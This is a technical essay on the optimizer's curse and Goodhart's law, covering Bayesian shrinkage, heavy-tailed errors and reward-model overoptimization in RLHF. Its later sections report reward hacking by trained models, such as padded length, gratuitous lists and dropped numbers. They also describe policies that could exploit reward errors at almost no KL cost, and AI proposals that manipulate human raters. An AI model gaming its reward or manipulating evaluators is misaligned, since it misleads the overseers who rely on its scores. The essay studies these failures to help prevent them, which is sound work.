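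Choosing by raw average works well here because the experiments divide visitors evenly among the versions, so the averages are about equally noisy. When the noise differs, as in the Arbital example, choosing by raw average can lead to terrible choices.

### What if nobody knows the right prior?

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* applies Bayesian correction to a much harder decision. It uses a hypothetical case in which Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, looks at an analysis that gives reducing existential risk from AI an astronomical expected value. The post advises combining the analysis with "an appropriate prior". A commenter replied that it isn't obvious what prior to use in this sort of case.

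I think this is the most serious practical objection to the remedy, and the A/B tests show why.

The variance of a batch of estimates is τ² + σ², the variance of the true values plus the variance of the error. Meta can separate the two because it knows σ² from its sample sizes. Nobody knows σ² for an analysis of existential risk, where most of the error lies in the assumptions. There is also no set of similar past projects with known results from which to estimate τ².

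The shape of the prior can matter even more than its width. Suppose a typical charity does 1 unit of good per dollar, and a speculative analysis puts a new one at a million. If the prior is normal with a mean and standard deviation of 1, and the analysis's error has a standard deviation of a million, the posterior mean is 1.000001, so the analysis barely changes the estimate. Suppose instead that the prior and the error are both normal on a log scale, each with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. Shrinkage then halves the number of zeros, and the charity's median value is 1,000 units per dollar. Both models sound reasonable, but their results differ by a factor of about 1,000, and the analysis can't show which model is right.

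In 2011, Karnofsky argued that rough estimates of expected value need a Bayesian adjustment, but that people can rarely make it well with an explicit formula and that most attempts adjust far too little. GiveWell therefore generally preferred strong evidence of a large benefit to weak evidence of an enormous one.

One reply is that nobody can avoid having a prior. Taking an estimate at face value means setting b to 1, which assumes that τ² is infinite and that an astronomically good project is no more surprising than an ordinary one. Hardly anyone believes that, so a rough prior will often be an improvement, but it isn't guaranteed to be. When Mudd and colleagues simulated product changes whose true effects had very heavy tails, shrinkage with a normal prior did worse than no shrinkage.

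Choosing well can require a less accurate prior than forecasting well. Coey and Hung study a chooser who must select a fixed share of many options with unequal noise, and compare her with someone who knows the true prior. Errors in her estimated prior change her decision only for options close to the cutoff, and swapping two of those loses little value. As her prior improves, she makes fewer mistakes and loses less from each. With 100 times as many experiments, her estimate of a simple prior becomes about 10 times as accurate, while her loss relative to someone who knows the true prior falls about 100-fold.

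They checked this with simulations based on 4,677 headline experiments from the website Upworthy, in which the chooser had to select the top 10%. Selections made with a normal prior, which didn't fit the data well, were still better than those made with the raw estimates, though the losses never approached zero. The blog post *Visual demonstration of Optimizer's curse* gives a smaller example, in which a trader uses noisy forecasts to decide when to sell a stock, and forecasts for later dates are noisier. If she picks the date with the highest forecast, buying more forecasts eventually makes her poorer, until she would do better to pick a date at random. If she instead updates a prior over possible price curves, more forecasts help her, even though none of the curves she considers is exactly right.

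These results are encouraging for a company with thousands of experiments but don't help much with Karnofsky's decision. Upworthy's headlines resemble one another and have errors of known size. The details of the trader's curves are wrong, but she is right that the price has a single peak and that later forecasts are noisier.

When the options are very different, reducing the noise may be more useful than arguing about the prior, because people with quite different priors will agree if σ² becomes small enough. Another commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* recommends spending most of the remaining research effort on trying to refute the options that look best. A chooser can also repeat the calculation with several priors. In the Arbital example, priors with standard deviations of 10 and 20 both almost always favor a good option, so she wouldn't have to decide which prior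 is right. If a prior with a standard deviation of 50 also seemed plausible, she would need better estimates of the noisy options before choosing.

GiveWell does some of this. It restricts one of its funds to programs with extensive evidence from randomized trials, which makes the noise in their estimates more nearly equal. It also multiplies the estimated benefits of deworming by 0.13, because the evidence that deworming raises incomes comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment. If the prior mean is zero, a b of 0.13 implies errors about 2.6 times as large as the real differences between programs. Anyone who disagrees with the figure can say whether they would change the size of the errors or the size of the real differences.

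## Why is this called the mild form of Goodhart's law, and when is it not mild?

In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the blog post that set out the four types of Goodhart's law, Garrabrant calls regressional Goodhart "by far the most benign" type but also the hardest to avoid. A basketball scout can avoid causal Goodhart by choosing among existing players instead of trying to make anyone taller, and he can keep players from lying about their height by measuring them himself. But height will still be an imperfect guide to talent.

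Garrabrant calls this form of Goodhart's law benign because, if noise is the only problem, the option with the highest proxy value is still the best bet. This is true when values and errors are both normally distributed and all the estimates are equally noisy. In other cases, choosing that option can fail badly, and sometimes strong selection for the proxy achieves nothing.

### Why normal noise is mild

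With normal distributions, the posterior mean is m + b(U − m). It rises in a straight line with U, so a higher score always means a higher expected value. In *How much do you believe your results?*, Eric Neyman gives the example of trials in which the quality of an intervention and the noise of the trial both have a standard deviation of 1. Here b is 0.5, so an intervention that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, and one that scores 8 has an expected quality of 4.

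Selecting by U is less effective than selecting by V would be, but it loses only a fixed proportion of the quality. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* calls the proxy "inefficient" but "not doomed." In Neyman's example, the top 1% of interventions by score have an average quality of 1.88, while the top 1% by quality average 2.67. For the top one in a million, the figures are 3.50 and 4.95. In both cases, selecting by the noisy score achieves 71% of the average quality that selecting by a perfect score would.

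The disappointment itself does little harm here. If the executive's analysts ranked her projects without putting dollar figures on them, she would approve the same one and earn the same amount, but she would have no forecast to compare it with.

This makes it doubtful that regressional Goodhart is an example of Goodhart's law. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to Garrabrant's post, points out that the law describes a measure that stops being a good measure. If seven-footers are better at basketball on average than men of 6'3", height was a decent but imperfect guide before the scout used it, and it is no worse a guide among the very tall. The reply suggests keeping the name "Goodhart" for failures beyond the error any imperfect measure must cause. Garrabrant himself thinks adversarial Goodhart is the main mechanism behind the original law.

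Stricter selection does weaken the correlation between quality and score. In Neyman's example, the correlation is 0.71 over all interventions, but only 0.30 among the top 1% by score and 0.18 among the top one in a million. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that with normal distributions it falls to zero as selection gets stricter, though extremely slowly. But it falls mainly because the selected scores are so similar, and the average quality of the selected interventions keeps rising. So the objection is right about the normal case, but we still need to ask how much depends on everything being normal.

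### A high score can be shared or due to one part

Normal errors are no longer mild when some estimates are much noisier than others. In the earlier Arbital example, the option with the highest estimate was a bad one 90% of the time. The rule can also fail when every option has the same error distribution, if that distribution has a heavy tail.

U is the sum of V and X, so a very high U needs a high V, a high X, or both. Suppose first that V and X are independent and standard normal, so the probability density of each is proportional to e^(−x²/2). If they add up to 10, they could both be 5, with a joint density proportional to e^(−12.5) × e^(−12.5) = e^(−25), or they could be 10 and 0, with a joint density proportional to e^(−50). The even split is about 70 billion times as likely. When U is very high, V and X are therefore almost certainly both high, so a high U is good evidence of a high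 V.

Now suppose both densities are instead proportional to e^(−√|x|), which falls much more slowly. If V and X add up to 100, an even split has a density proportional to e^(−14.1), and a split of 100 and 0 has one proportional to e^(−10). The lopsided split is now about 60 times as likely as the even one. One of V and X is probably enormous and the other ordinary, so we then have to ask which one is enormous.

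*Too Much Good News is Bad News* (2024) connects this to older work in statistics. In their textbook, Nair, Wierman and Zwart call the two cases "conspiracies" and "catastrophes". A large total is a conspiracy if every part contributes to it and a catastrophe if a single part is responsible. O'Hagan and Pericchi reviewed the conditions under which a Bayesian should reject an observation that conflicts with the prior. Broadly, the Bayesian should reject it when the noise has a fatter tail than the signal. If both have heavy tails, the posterior can have two peaks, one where the surprising result is nearly all signal and one where it is nearly all noise.

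### Thomas and Kwa's theorem

In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa (2023) asked what happens to V as selection gets stricter. They modeled optimization as choosing at random among the options with a U of at least t, and made selection stricter by raising t. Their theorem needs three definitions, which Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) state precisely in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. In these definitions, P(X > x) is the probability that the error X exceeds x.

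- X is *heavy-tailed* if e^(cx) · P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive c. In other words, large errors become rare more slowly than any exponential.
- X is *subexponential* if, for two independent errors, P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) approaches 2 as x grows. This is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed. The ratio is 2 because the total is large about as often as one of the two errors is large by itself, and there are two of them. With standard normal errors the ratio is already about 11,000 at x = 6.
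- V has a *sufficiently lighter* tail than X if t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) approaches zero for some p greater than 1.

Power laws and lognormal distributions are subexponential, and so are tails that fall like e^(−x^a) with a between 0 and 1.

The theorem has two halves, and both assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite mean:

1. If X is subexponential and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, then E[V | U ≥ t] returns to E[V] as t grows.
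2. If V has no upper limit and P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) approaches zero, then E[V | U ≥ t] grows without limit.

Normal errors and errors with a maximum size both satisfy the condition in the second half. In the first half, options selected for a high enough score are no better on average than options picked at random.

Both halves depend on how much an extra unit of V raises an option's chance of passing. An option worth v passes if its error is at least t − v. With standard normal errors and a threshold of 20, an option worth 1 is about 300 million times as likely to pass as one worth 0, so the options that pass are overwhelmingly the better ones. If the errors instead have a density proportional to e^(−√|x|) and the threshold is 100,000, an option worth 10 is only 1.6% more likely to pass than one worth 0. The error's tail is so flat at that distance that the options that pass have about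 the same mix of values as those that fail.

The condition on V's tail deals with the rare options that pass because they are excellent. Suppose V has the same distribution as X but on half the scale. V exceeds 100 about once for every 46 times that X does, so at a threshold of 100 the excellent options add roughly 100/46, or 2.2, to the average V. V exceeds 1,000 only once for every 350,000 times that X does, so at that threshold they add about 0.003. For this contribution to shrink, excellent options have to become rare faster than the threshold rises, which is why the theorem requires p to be greater than 1.

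If V has the heavier tail, the theorem applies with V and X swapped. A very high score is then almost entirely true value, so the chooser can believe it.

Exponential errors are the borderline case. With them, an extra unit of V multiplies an option's chance of passing by the same factor at every high threshold, so stricter selection eventually stops helping but doesn't undo the earlier gains. In an example from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If exponential errors average 0.1, the average V of the selected options rises to about 0.90 and stays there as selection gets stricter.

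They also replace the exponential errors with a power law, and the gains disappear. The following figures use a density that falls as x^(−3.5), the exponent in their plots, with errors small enough that U and V have a correlation of 0.99 over all the options.

| Options selected by U | Average V |
|---|---|
| All | 0.50 |
| Top 2% | 0.96 |
| Top 1 in 18,500 | 0.64 |
| Top 1 in 2.2 million | 0.52 |

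A measure that has a 0.99 correlation with the true value is safe for picking the top 2% of options. It can be unsafe for much stricter selection, because the result then depends on rare large errors, and the correlation mostly reflects ordinary options.

In this example, U and V even become negatively correlated among the selected options. With a threshold of 10, an option worth 0 needs an error of at least 10 to pass, and an option worth 1 needs an error of at least 9. When power-law errors exceed a high minimum, they exceed it on average by an amount proportional to that minimum. The worthless options that pass therefore score 16.7 on average, while those worth 1 score 16. The measure has ceased to be a good measure here, so the objection that regressional Goodhart isn't Goodhart no longer applies.

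### Why independent errors can't make things worse than no selection

Independent errors can't make the average V lower than it would be under a random choice, however heavy the tail of the errors. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical appendix to Thomas and Kwa's post, has a short proof.

An option with error x passes only if its V is at least t − x. Because the error is independent of V, the average V of all options with error x is E[V]. Requiring a minimum V can't lower that average, so the ones that pass have an average V of at least E[V]. This is true for every x, so it's also true of all passing options together.

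One commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* disliked the word "catastrophic" because being as badly off as if you hadn't optimized is "where we started from". The commenter also said an AI company might take the theorem as proof that the worst case is harmless. One of the authors replied that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses one skill completely while learning another. He added that a random outcome isn't always harmless, because a very capable system that put the world into a random state would cause a catastrophe in the ordinary sense.

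Both are partly right. The executive could get the unselected average by picking a project at random, so she loses her analysts' fees and the gains that more moderate selection would have brought. Whether that is a disaster depends on how bad the average option is, which the theorem doesn't determine.

### When a Bayesian turns down the top score

Thomas and Kwa's chooser accepts any option that scores above a threshold. A Bayesian who knows the error distribution can do better by calculating the posterior mean for each score. Fischer, benjaminko and colleagues (2023) did this for several examples in *AISC team report*, a project at AI Safety Camp, where small teams research AI safety.

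In one example from Fischer and colleagues, each action has a normal error whose standard deviation is drawn from an exponential distribution. The chooser sees the score but not the standard deviation. They found that the posterior mean peaks at a fairly low score and then declines toward the prior mean as the score rises, whether the true values are normal or spread evenly over a short interval.

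The table below gives the results for standard normal true values and error standard deviations that average 0.3, the setting in Fischer and colleagues' code. The last column shows what the chooser would believe if she knew the overall variance of the errors but assumed they were normal.

| Score | Share of options that score higher | Correct posterior mean | Posterior mean if she assumes normal errors |
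|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 30 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1 in 260 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1 in 2,200 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 1 in 45,000 | 1.4 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 1 in 5 million | 1.1 | 8.5 |

The posterior mean peaks at a score of about 3.4. Beyond that point, a higher score is mainly evidence that the action's estimate is unusually noisy. A score of 10 suggests that the standard deviation of the estimate's error was about 3, ten times the average, so Bayesian correction shrinks the estimate heavily.

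With a few hundred options, the highest score will usually be near the score where expected value peaks, so choosing the top scorer works well. With a million options, the highest score will typically be about 8.5, and the option with that score is worth only about 1.2 on average. More than 3,000 other options score between 3 and 4 and are worth about 2.3 on average, so a Bayesian would choose one of those instead.

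Fischer and colleagues also varied the tails of V and X separately, using densities that fall like e^(−|x|^β). A β of 2 gives the normal distribution, and a smaller β gives a heavier tail. The posterior mean rose without limit except when the error had the heavier tail and its β was at most 1. This agrees with Thomas and Kwa's theorem.

In another example, called "Goodhart's rollercoaster", the trouble isn't confined to extreme scores. The errors cluster tightly around −1, 0 and 1. If true values lie between −0.5 and 0.5, a score of 0.4 points to a true value of about 0.4, but a score of 0.6 points to an error of about 1 and a true value of about −0.4. The posterior mean therefore rises and falls several times as the score increases.

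In all these examples, Bayesian correction still works for a chooser with the right prior and error distribution. She only has to give up the rule of always choosing the highest-scoring option.

But she needs to know the error distribution far out in its tail. The last two columns of the table agree at a score of 2, where she would have plenty of past cases to learn from. At a score of 10 they differ by a factor of nearly eight, and she might see one such case in five million. Fischer and colleagues warn that the best-looking actions usually lie away from the region where the designers have data, so the result depends heavily on prior assumptions about how reliable the proxy is. Abram Demski once claimed that Bayesian reasoning beats regressional Goodhart, but he withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* and said that Bayesian reasoning doesn't fully beat even this type.

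### What if the error depends on the value?

Thomas and Kwa's theorem assumes V and X are independent. In a review of their post, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy calls this implausible. People usually worry about Goodhart's law because a proxy behaves differently in different domains. Smiles on human-looking faces ordinarily indicate happy humans, but not in a world with far more lifelike dummies than people. Thomas and Kwa's example was a human who rates AI-written proposals for alignment research. Kosoy replies that an expert's rating may be a good guide to ordinary proposals, but not to one that contains "superhumanly clever manipulation". She doesn't expect errors like these to behave like independent noise.

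Thomas and Kwa concede much of this. They expect complicated plans to have larger effects on the world and to be harder to evaluate, so V and X would both vary more among such plans. They note that dependence can sometimes help, because some very good plans, such as formal proofs, are easy to check. The author who defended the word "catastrophic" also thinks extremal Goodhart is more important overall. Thomas and Kwa assumed independence to show that even well-behaved errors can ruin a selection.

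Independence matters for the reassuring half of the theorem too. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which V is standard normal and the estimates are unbiased. Options worth between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error at all. If every option had those errors, an option that scored 100 would be worth 20 on average. But in this case it is worth less than 1, because a normal error of 99 is vastly more likely than a true value of 100. Removing the errors from the best options has made the selection much worse, because those options no longer get lucky. (Kwa and colleagues say that the average V of the selected options approaches 0. It actually approaches 1, because a higher V still helps an option to pass among the noisy ones, but it stays bounded either way.)

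Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence more systematically. They sort the outcomes of strict selection by what happens to the goal:

- With no Goodhart effect, the proxy stays correlated with the goal, and the goal approaches its maximum.
- In the benign form, the correlation fades to zero but the goal still approaches its maximum.
- In the weak form, the goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
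- In the strong form, the goal falls to its minimum.

They find that if V and X are jointly normal and V varies more than X, the effect is benign however strongly the two depend on each other. For a high threshold t, the average V of the selected options is approximately

t · (Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2 Cov(V, X)).

The numerator is the covariance between V and U, and the denominator is the variance of U, so the average V rises with t as long as V and U are positively correlated. When V and U are jointly normal, a proxy that is useful on ordinary options therefore remains useful however high t is, even if its errors depend on the goal, so that dependence alone isn't enough to cause serious harm.

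In the strong form of Goodhart's law, selecting the highest-scoring options is worse than not selecting at all. This can happen when the error is heavy-tailed and depends on the true value. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second example, V is never negative and averages 1. The error X follows a power law and tends to be larger for options with lower V. The highest scores then come from the options with the lowest values, and the average V of the selected options falls toward zero.

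They find, surprisingly, that V falls faster when the error has a lighter power-law tail. This is true for a given threshold, but fewer options reach that threshold when the tail is lighter. In the limit, the average V of the selected options equals the fraction selected, whatever the exponent. A chooser who takes the top one in a million gets an average V of about one millionth.

The harm can also be unlimited. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which V has no lower limit and the error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of V, but a heavier tail for worse options. The very highest scores therefore come from terrible options, and the average V of the selected options falls without limit. Checking only the mean and variance of the errors would not reveal the problem.

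A Bayesian who knew how the error depended on the value could still avoid these options, just as she could pass over the highest scores in the AI Safety Camp examples. But she would have to know in advance that the worst options produce the largest errors, and a record of ordinary choices might contain no evidence of this.

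## Where does the curse appear in AI training, and how well do corrections work there?

A developer who wants a language model to give better answers has much the same problem as the executive. People can't judge every answer the model might write, so the developer trains a second model, called a *reward model*, to estimate how much people would like each one. The reward model's score for an answer is U, and the answer's real quality is V.

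To train a reward model, developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They then fit the model to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts the preference. In the usual formula, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is A's score minus B's. If A scores 1 point higher, people should prefer it 73% of the time.

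The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-n sampling*. The language model writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The optimizer's curse applies here, with the reward model in place of the analysts. If true quality and error are normally distributed with equal variance, the winning answer's true quality will on average be only half as far above the mean as its score is, as in the earlier example with 100 options.

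Unlike the analysts in the executive's case, who make a different error each time they assess a project, a reward model makes the same error every time it scores the same answer. The errors vary only from answer to answer, or between separately trained reward models.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers use the scores to change the language model itself. They adjust it in many small steps, usually with an algorithm called PPO, to make it more likely to write high-scoring answers.

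### Measuring optimization pressure in nats

Researchers measure how hard a model has been optimized by how far its distribution of answers has moved from the original one, usually using the *KL divergence*. This is the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the answers the new model gives. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that always gives an answer it used to give one time in 1,000 has moved ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

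For best-of-n there is an exact formula. Let u be the share of ordinary answers that score lower than a given answer. The original model produces every value of u equally often, while best-of-n produces u with density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of ln(n·u^(n−1)), which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That last average is −1/n, so

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The KL divergence is therefore 3.6 nats for best-of-100 and 10 nats for best-of-60,000. If some answers tie, the formula gives an upper limit. The highest of n normal draws grows roughly like √(2 ln n), so the gain from best-of-n should grow roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. This is why researchers usually plot scores against √KL.

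### Overestimated actions in Q-learning

The curse also affects training methods that have no reward model. In *Q-learning*, an agent learns the value of each action in each situation. It estimates this value as the immediate reward plus the value of the best next action, which it takes to be the highest of its current estimates for the next situation.

Suppose an agent has ten actions available in every situation, each with a true value of zero, and its estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates averages 1.54. The agent uses this overestimate to calculate values for earlier situations, where taking the highest estimate adds another 1.54. If the agent discounts each later step by 10% and the noise stays the same size, the overestimate grows to 0.9 × 1.54/(1 − 0.9), or about 13.9.

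In 2010 van Hasselt proposed *double Q-learning*, which keeps two sets of estimates learned from different experience. One set picks the best next action and the other supplies its value. This is the same idea as cross-fitting, and it removes the overestimate in the example completely because the two sets have separate errors. When the actions' true values differ, the method tends to underestimate the value of the best action, because the first set sometimes picks a worse one.

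### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's gold reward model

Measuring the curse in RLHF requires knowing V, and human judgments are too expensive to collect for every answer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and defined its score as the true value. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, kept 10% for testing, and trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

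They then optimized against each proxy and checked the gold score. It rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. This fall is called *overoptimization*. With d for √KL, the following curves fitted the gold score well:

- Best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets the early gains and β sets how soon they run out. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve does so at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results of a run with 60,000.

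Larger proxies had a smaller β. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both.

Gao and colleagues also derived the effect of noise alone. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent normal noise, the expected gold score rises linearly with the proxy score, with a slope equal to the shrinkage factor b. That line never turns down, so either the noise isn't normal or something else is happening. They suspect extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may give high scores to answers far longer than anyone wants. They think regressional Goodhart makes the gold score rise more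 slowly than the proxy score, and extremal Goodhart mostly accounts for β.

### Why light-tailed noise flattens the curve

A simple case shows why. Suppose half of all answers are correct (V = 1) and half wrong (V = 0), and each score is V plus an independent error with density p. A correct answer is then p(s − 1)/p(s) times as likely as a wrong one to score s. The table shows how often an answer with a given score is correct, for three error distributions.

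| Score | Normal error | Error with an exponential tail | Heavy-tailed error (Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 73% | 51% |

Accuracy falls only when the error is heavy-tailed, as in the earlier results on tails, and it falls no further than 50%, the accuracy of a random answer. With normal errors, accuracy levels off only because it can't exceed 100%.

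Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where*, prove this pattern for any true value with upper and lower limits. They also show that best-of-n results can turn down as n grows only if the relation between score and true value turns down first. A fall in the gold score therefore requires errors that are heavy-tailed or that depend on the true value. Only errors that depend on the true value can push the gold score below its starting level, because with independent errors best-of-n can't do worse than a random choice.

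A best-of-n experiment can miss the problem if n is too small. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, results always started to fall by best-of-512 when the errors followed a t distribution with up to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, results were still improving at that point, although in theory they must eventually fall.

### Unlimited reward at almost no KL cost

RLHF usually includes a *KL penalty*. To keep the trained model close to the original, it subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence between them from the reward. Kwa and colleagues asked whether this penalty protects the true value when the reward is wrong. They proved that if reward scores are heavy-tailed, a policy (a way of distributing probability over answers) can have an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

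A policy can raise its average score while staying close to the original model by very occasionally producing extremely high-scoring answers. Suppose the original model's scores exceed t with probability 1/t³. A policy that produces scores above 1,000 in 1% of its answers raises the average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original model. A policy that produces scores above a million in one answer out of 100,000 also raises the average by about 15, but its KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 112.5 nats.

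The true value, V, barely increases. If V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, changing the policy by 0.0003 nats can raise V's average by at most about 0.024. Nearly all of the second policy's extra reward is therefore error.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. It also requires heavy tails. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the average V without limit.

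Kwa and colleagues therefore examined the tails of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha:

- They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens (words or pieces of words) with each model. The Pythia model's scores looked roughly normal. Starling's were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.
- They had the chat model Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens and scored them with Starling. These scores also looked roughly normal.
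- They searched for text that Starling would score as highly as possible. A policy that used the best text they found in 1% of its answers would cost about 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

The test results suggest light tails, especially for text that a language model would plausibly write. But there are more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so a better search might find much higher scores. The tests also measured the tail of the whole score rather than of the error, although a light-tailed score usually means a light-tailed error.

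If the errors are light-tailed, noise can't explain the fall that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues think the fall probably happened because errors depend on true value, so that the answers with the largest errors tend to be bad. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

### What newer measurements add

Gui and colleagues tested best-of-n on answers whose correctness people or programs can check, so they didn't need a gold model. They tried 13 reward models on each of five tasks, for 65 combinations, with 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of the answers was at least as accurate as the average answer. In the other six, all on one Python programming benchmark, it was less accurate.

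With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy on that benchmark peaked at best-of-2 and fell 5.9 percentage points by best-of-32. With three others, accuracy fell from the start. Best-of-32 was less accurate than a random answer by 16.5 points with Starling 7B, 17.1 with InternLM2 7B and 7.6 with Nemotron 340B. Independent noise can't make selection worse than random, whatever the shape of its tail, so these three reward models must have tended to give their highest scores to wrong programs.

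Starling appears to be the reward model whose scores looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues. This supports their view that dependence matters more than tails, at least for code. The rarity of failures is also somewhat reassuring, but best-of-32 sampling reaches a KL divergence of only about 2.5 nats from the base model, and RLHF usually goes much further.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimization a given amount of data can support. They repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. In their theoretical model, true values are normal with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and K nats, no method can raise the average true value by more than

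σ√(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reason is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and nobody can do better than pick the best answer among those they know something about. The familiar ceiling on the highest of many normal draws then applies.

Adding data therefore raises the ceiling very slowly. If every comparison were relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 37%. In the experiment, the peak gold score followed the square root of ln M with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. Plain ln M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, but a straight line in M reached only 0.571.

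Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons would then justify about 2.3 more nats, which in best-of-n means sampling roughly ten times as many answers.

### Noise that differs between models and error they share

How well a correction works depends largely on whether different reward models make the same mistakes. Suppose a developer averages the scores of five reward models whose errors are equally large. If the errors are independent, the error of the average is 45% as large as that of a single model. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is 77% as large, and averaging a thousand models would only reduce it to 71%.

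If five reward models all overrate long answers, all five rank them too high. By contrast, an error that all the *options* share, such as a wrong estimate of the oil in a field, cancels out when someone ranks the options.

| Correction | How it works | Noise that differs between models | Error they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | Moves noisy results toward a prior mean | Corrects it | Leaves it |
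| Ensemble | Combines several reward models | Reduces it | Leaves it |
| Penalty for disagreement | Lowers a score when the models disagree | Reduces it | Leaves it |
| KL penalty | Keeps the model near the original | Limits its effect | Limits its effect |
| Held-out evaluation | Checks the chosen answers separately | Detects it | Detects it only if the check is free of the same error |

### Shrinkage in live tests

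Shrinkage works well when the noise comes from ordinary sampling. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to improve the instructions for Ash, a mental health chatbot. In each of eight rounds, they tested up to three new versions on real users for about 48 hours and adopted the one with the largest increase in users returning the next day, or kept the current version if none beat it.

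The winners' measured gains added up to a total improvement of 29.4%. Zhu and colleagues recognized that the winner's curse had inflated this figure, and empirical Bayes shrinkage reduced it to 13.2%. More than half of the apparent gain was therefore due to selection bias. The company's separate product data showed a 13.7% rise over the same period, close to the corrected figure, although other changes to the app may have contributed.

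The correction applies only to the measurement of retention. The company cares about users' mental health, but it chose retention because retention is much easier to record. Its earlier research linked greater use of the app to improved symptoms. If some instructions made people return without helping them, choosing by a perfect estimate of retention would still favor those instructions.

### Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

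Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) report the most encouraging results for ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds. To combine the proxies' scores, they compared using the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In some experiments they also flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among people.

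For best-of-n, the ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% when some were flipped. Using the lowest score or a variance penalty caused no overoptimization, even at best-of-12,500, but using the mean did when some labels were flipped. With PPO, all three methods also needed a KL penalty, but a small one was enough for the lowest score and the variance penalty. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

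Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding*, got less encouraging results with human preference data. They trained some ensembles whose members shared the same *pretraining*, the initial training on large amounts of text, and others whose members had each been through a separate pretraining run. They used the ensembles to pick the best summaries and had a larger reward model compare these with summaries from the original model:

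| Reward model used for selection | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with separate pretraining | 90.0% |

Separate pretraining removed about a third of the losses, so a good deal of the error differed between models. But Eisenstein and colleagues found five kinds of reward hacking that even these ensembles didn't prevent. After RLHF, about half of a chatbot's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All the reward models in the ensemble gave higher scores to outputs with these changes.

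Flipped labels are random, so models can fit them differently, but every model can learn people's slight preference for longer summaries from the data. This may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Eisenstein and colleagues add that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from their training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Ensembles also take more compute than a single reward model, and according to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), organizations typically train only one per domain. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced the compute needed by having the members share a network, with separate final layers, and found that this worked as well as a full ensemble. However, sharing a network means the members have even more in common.

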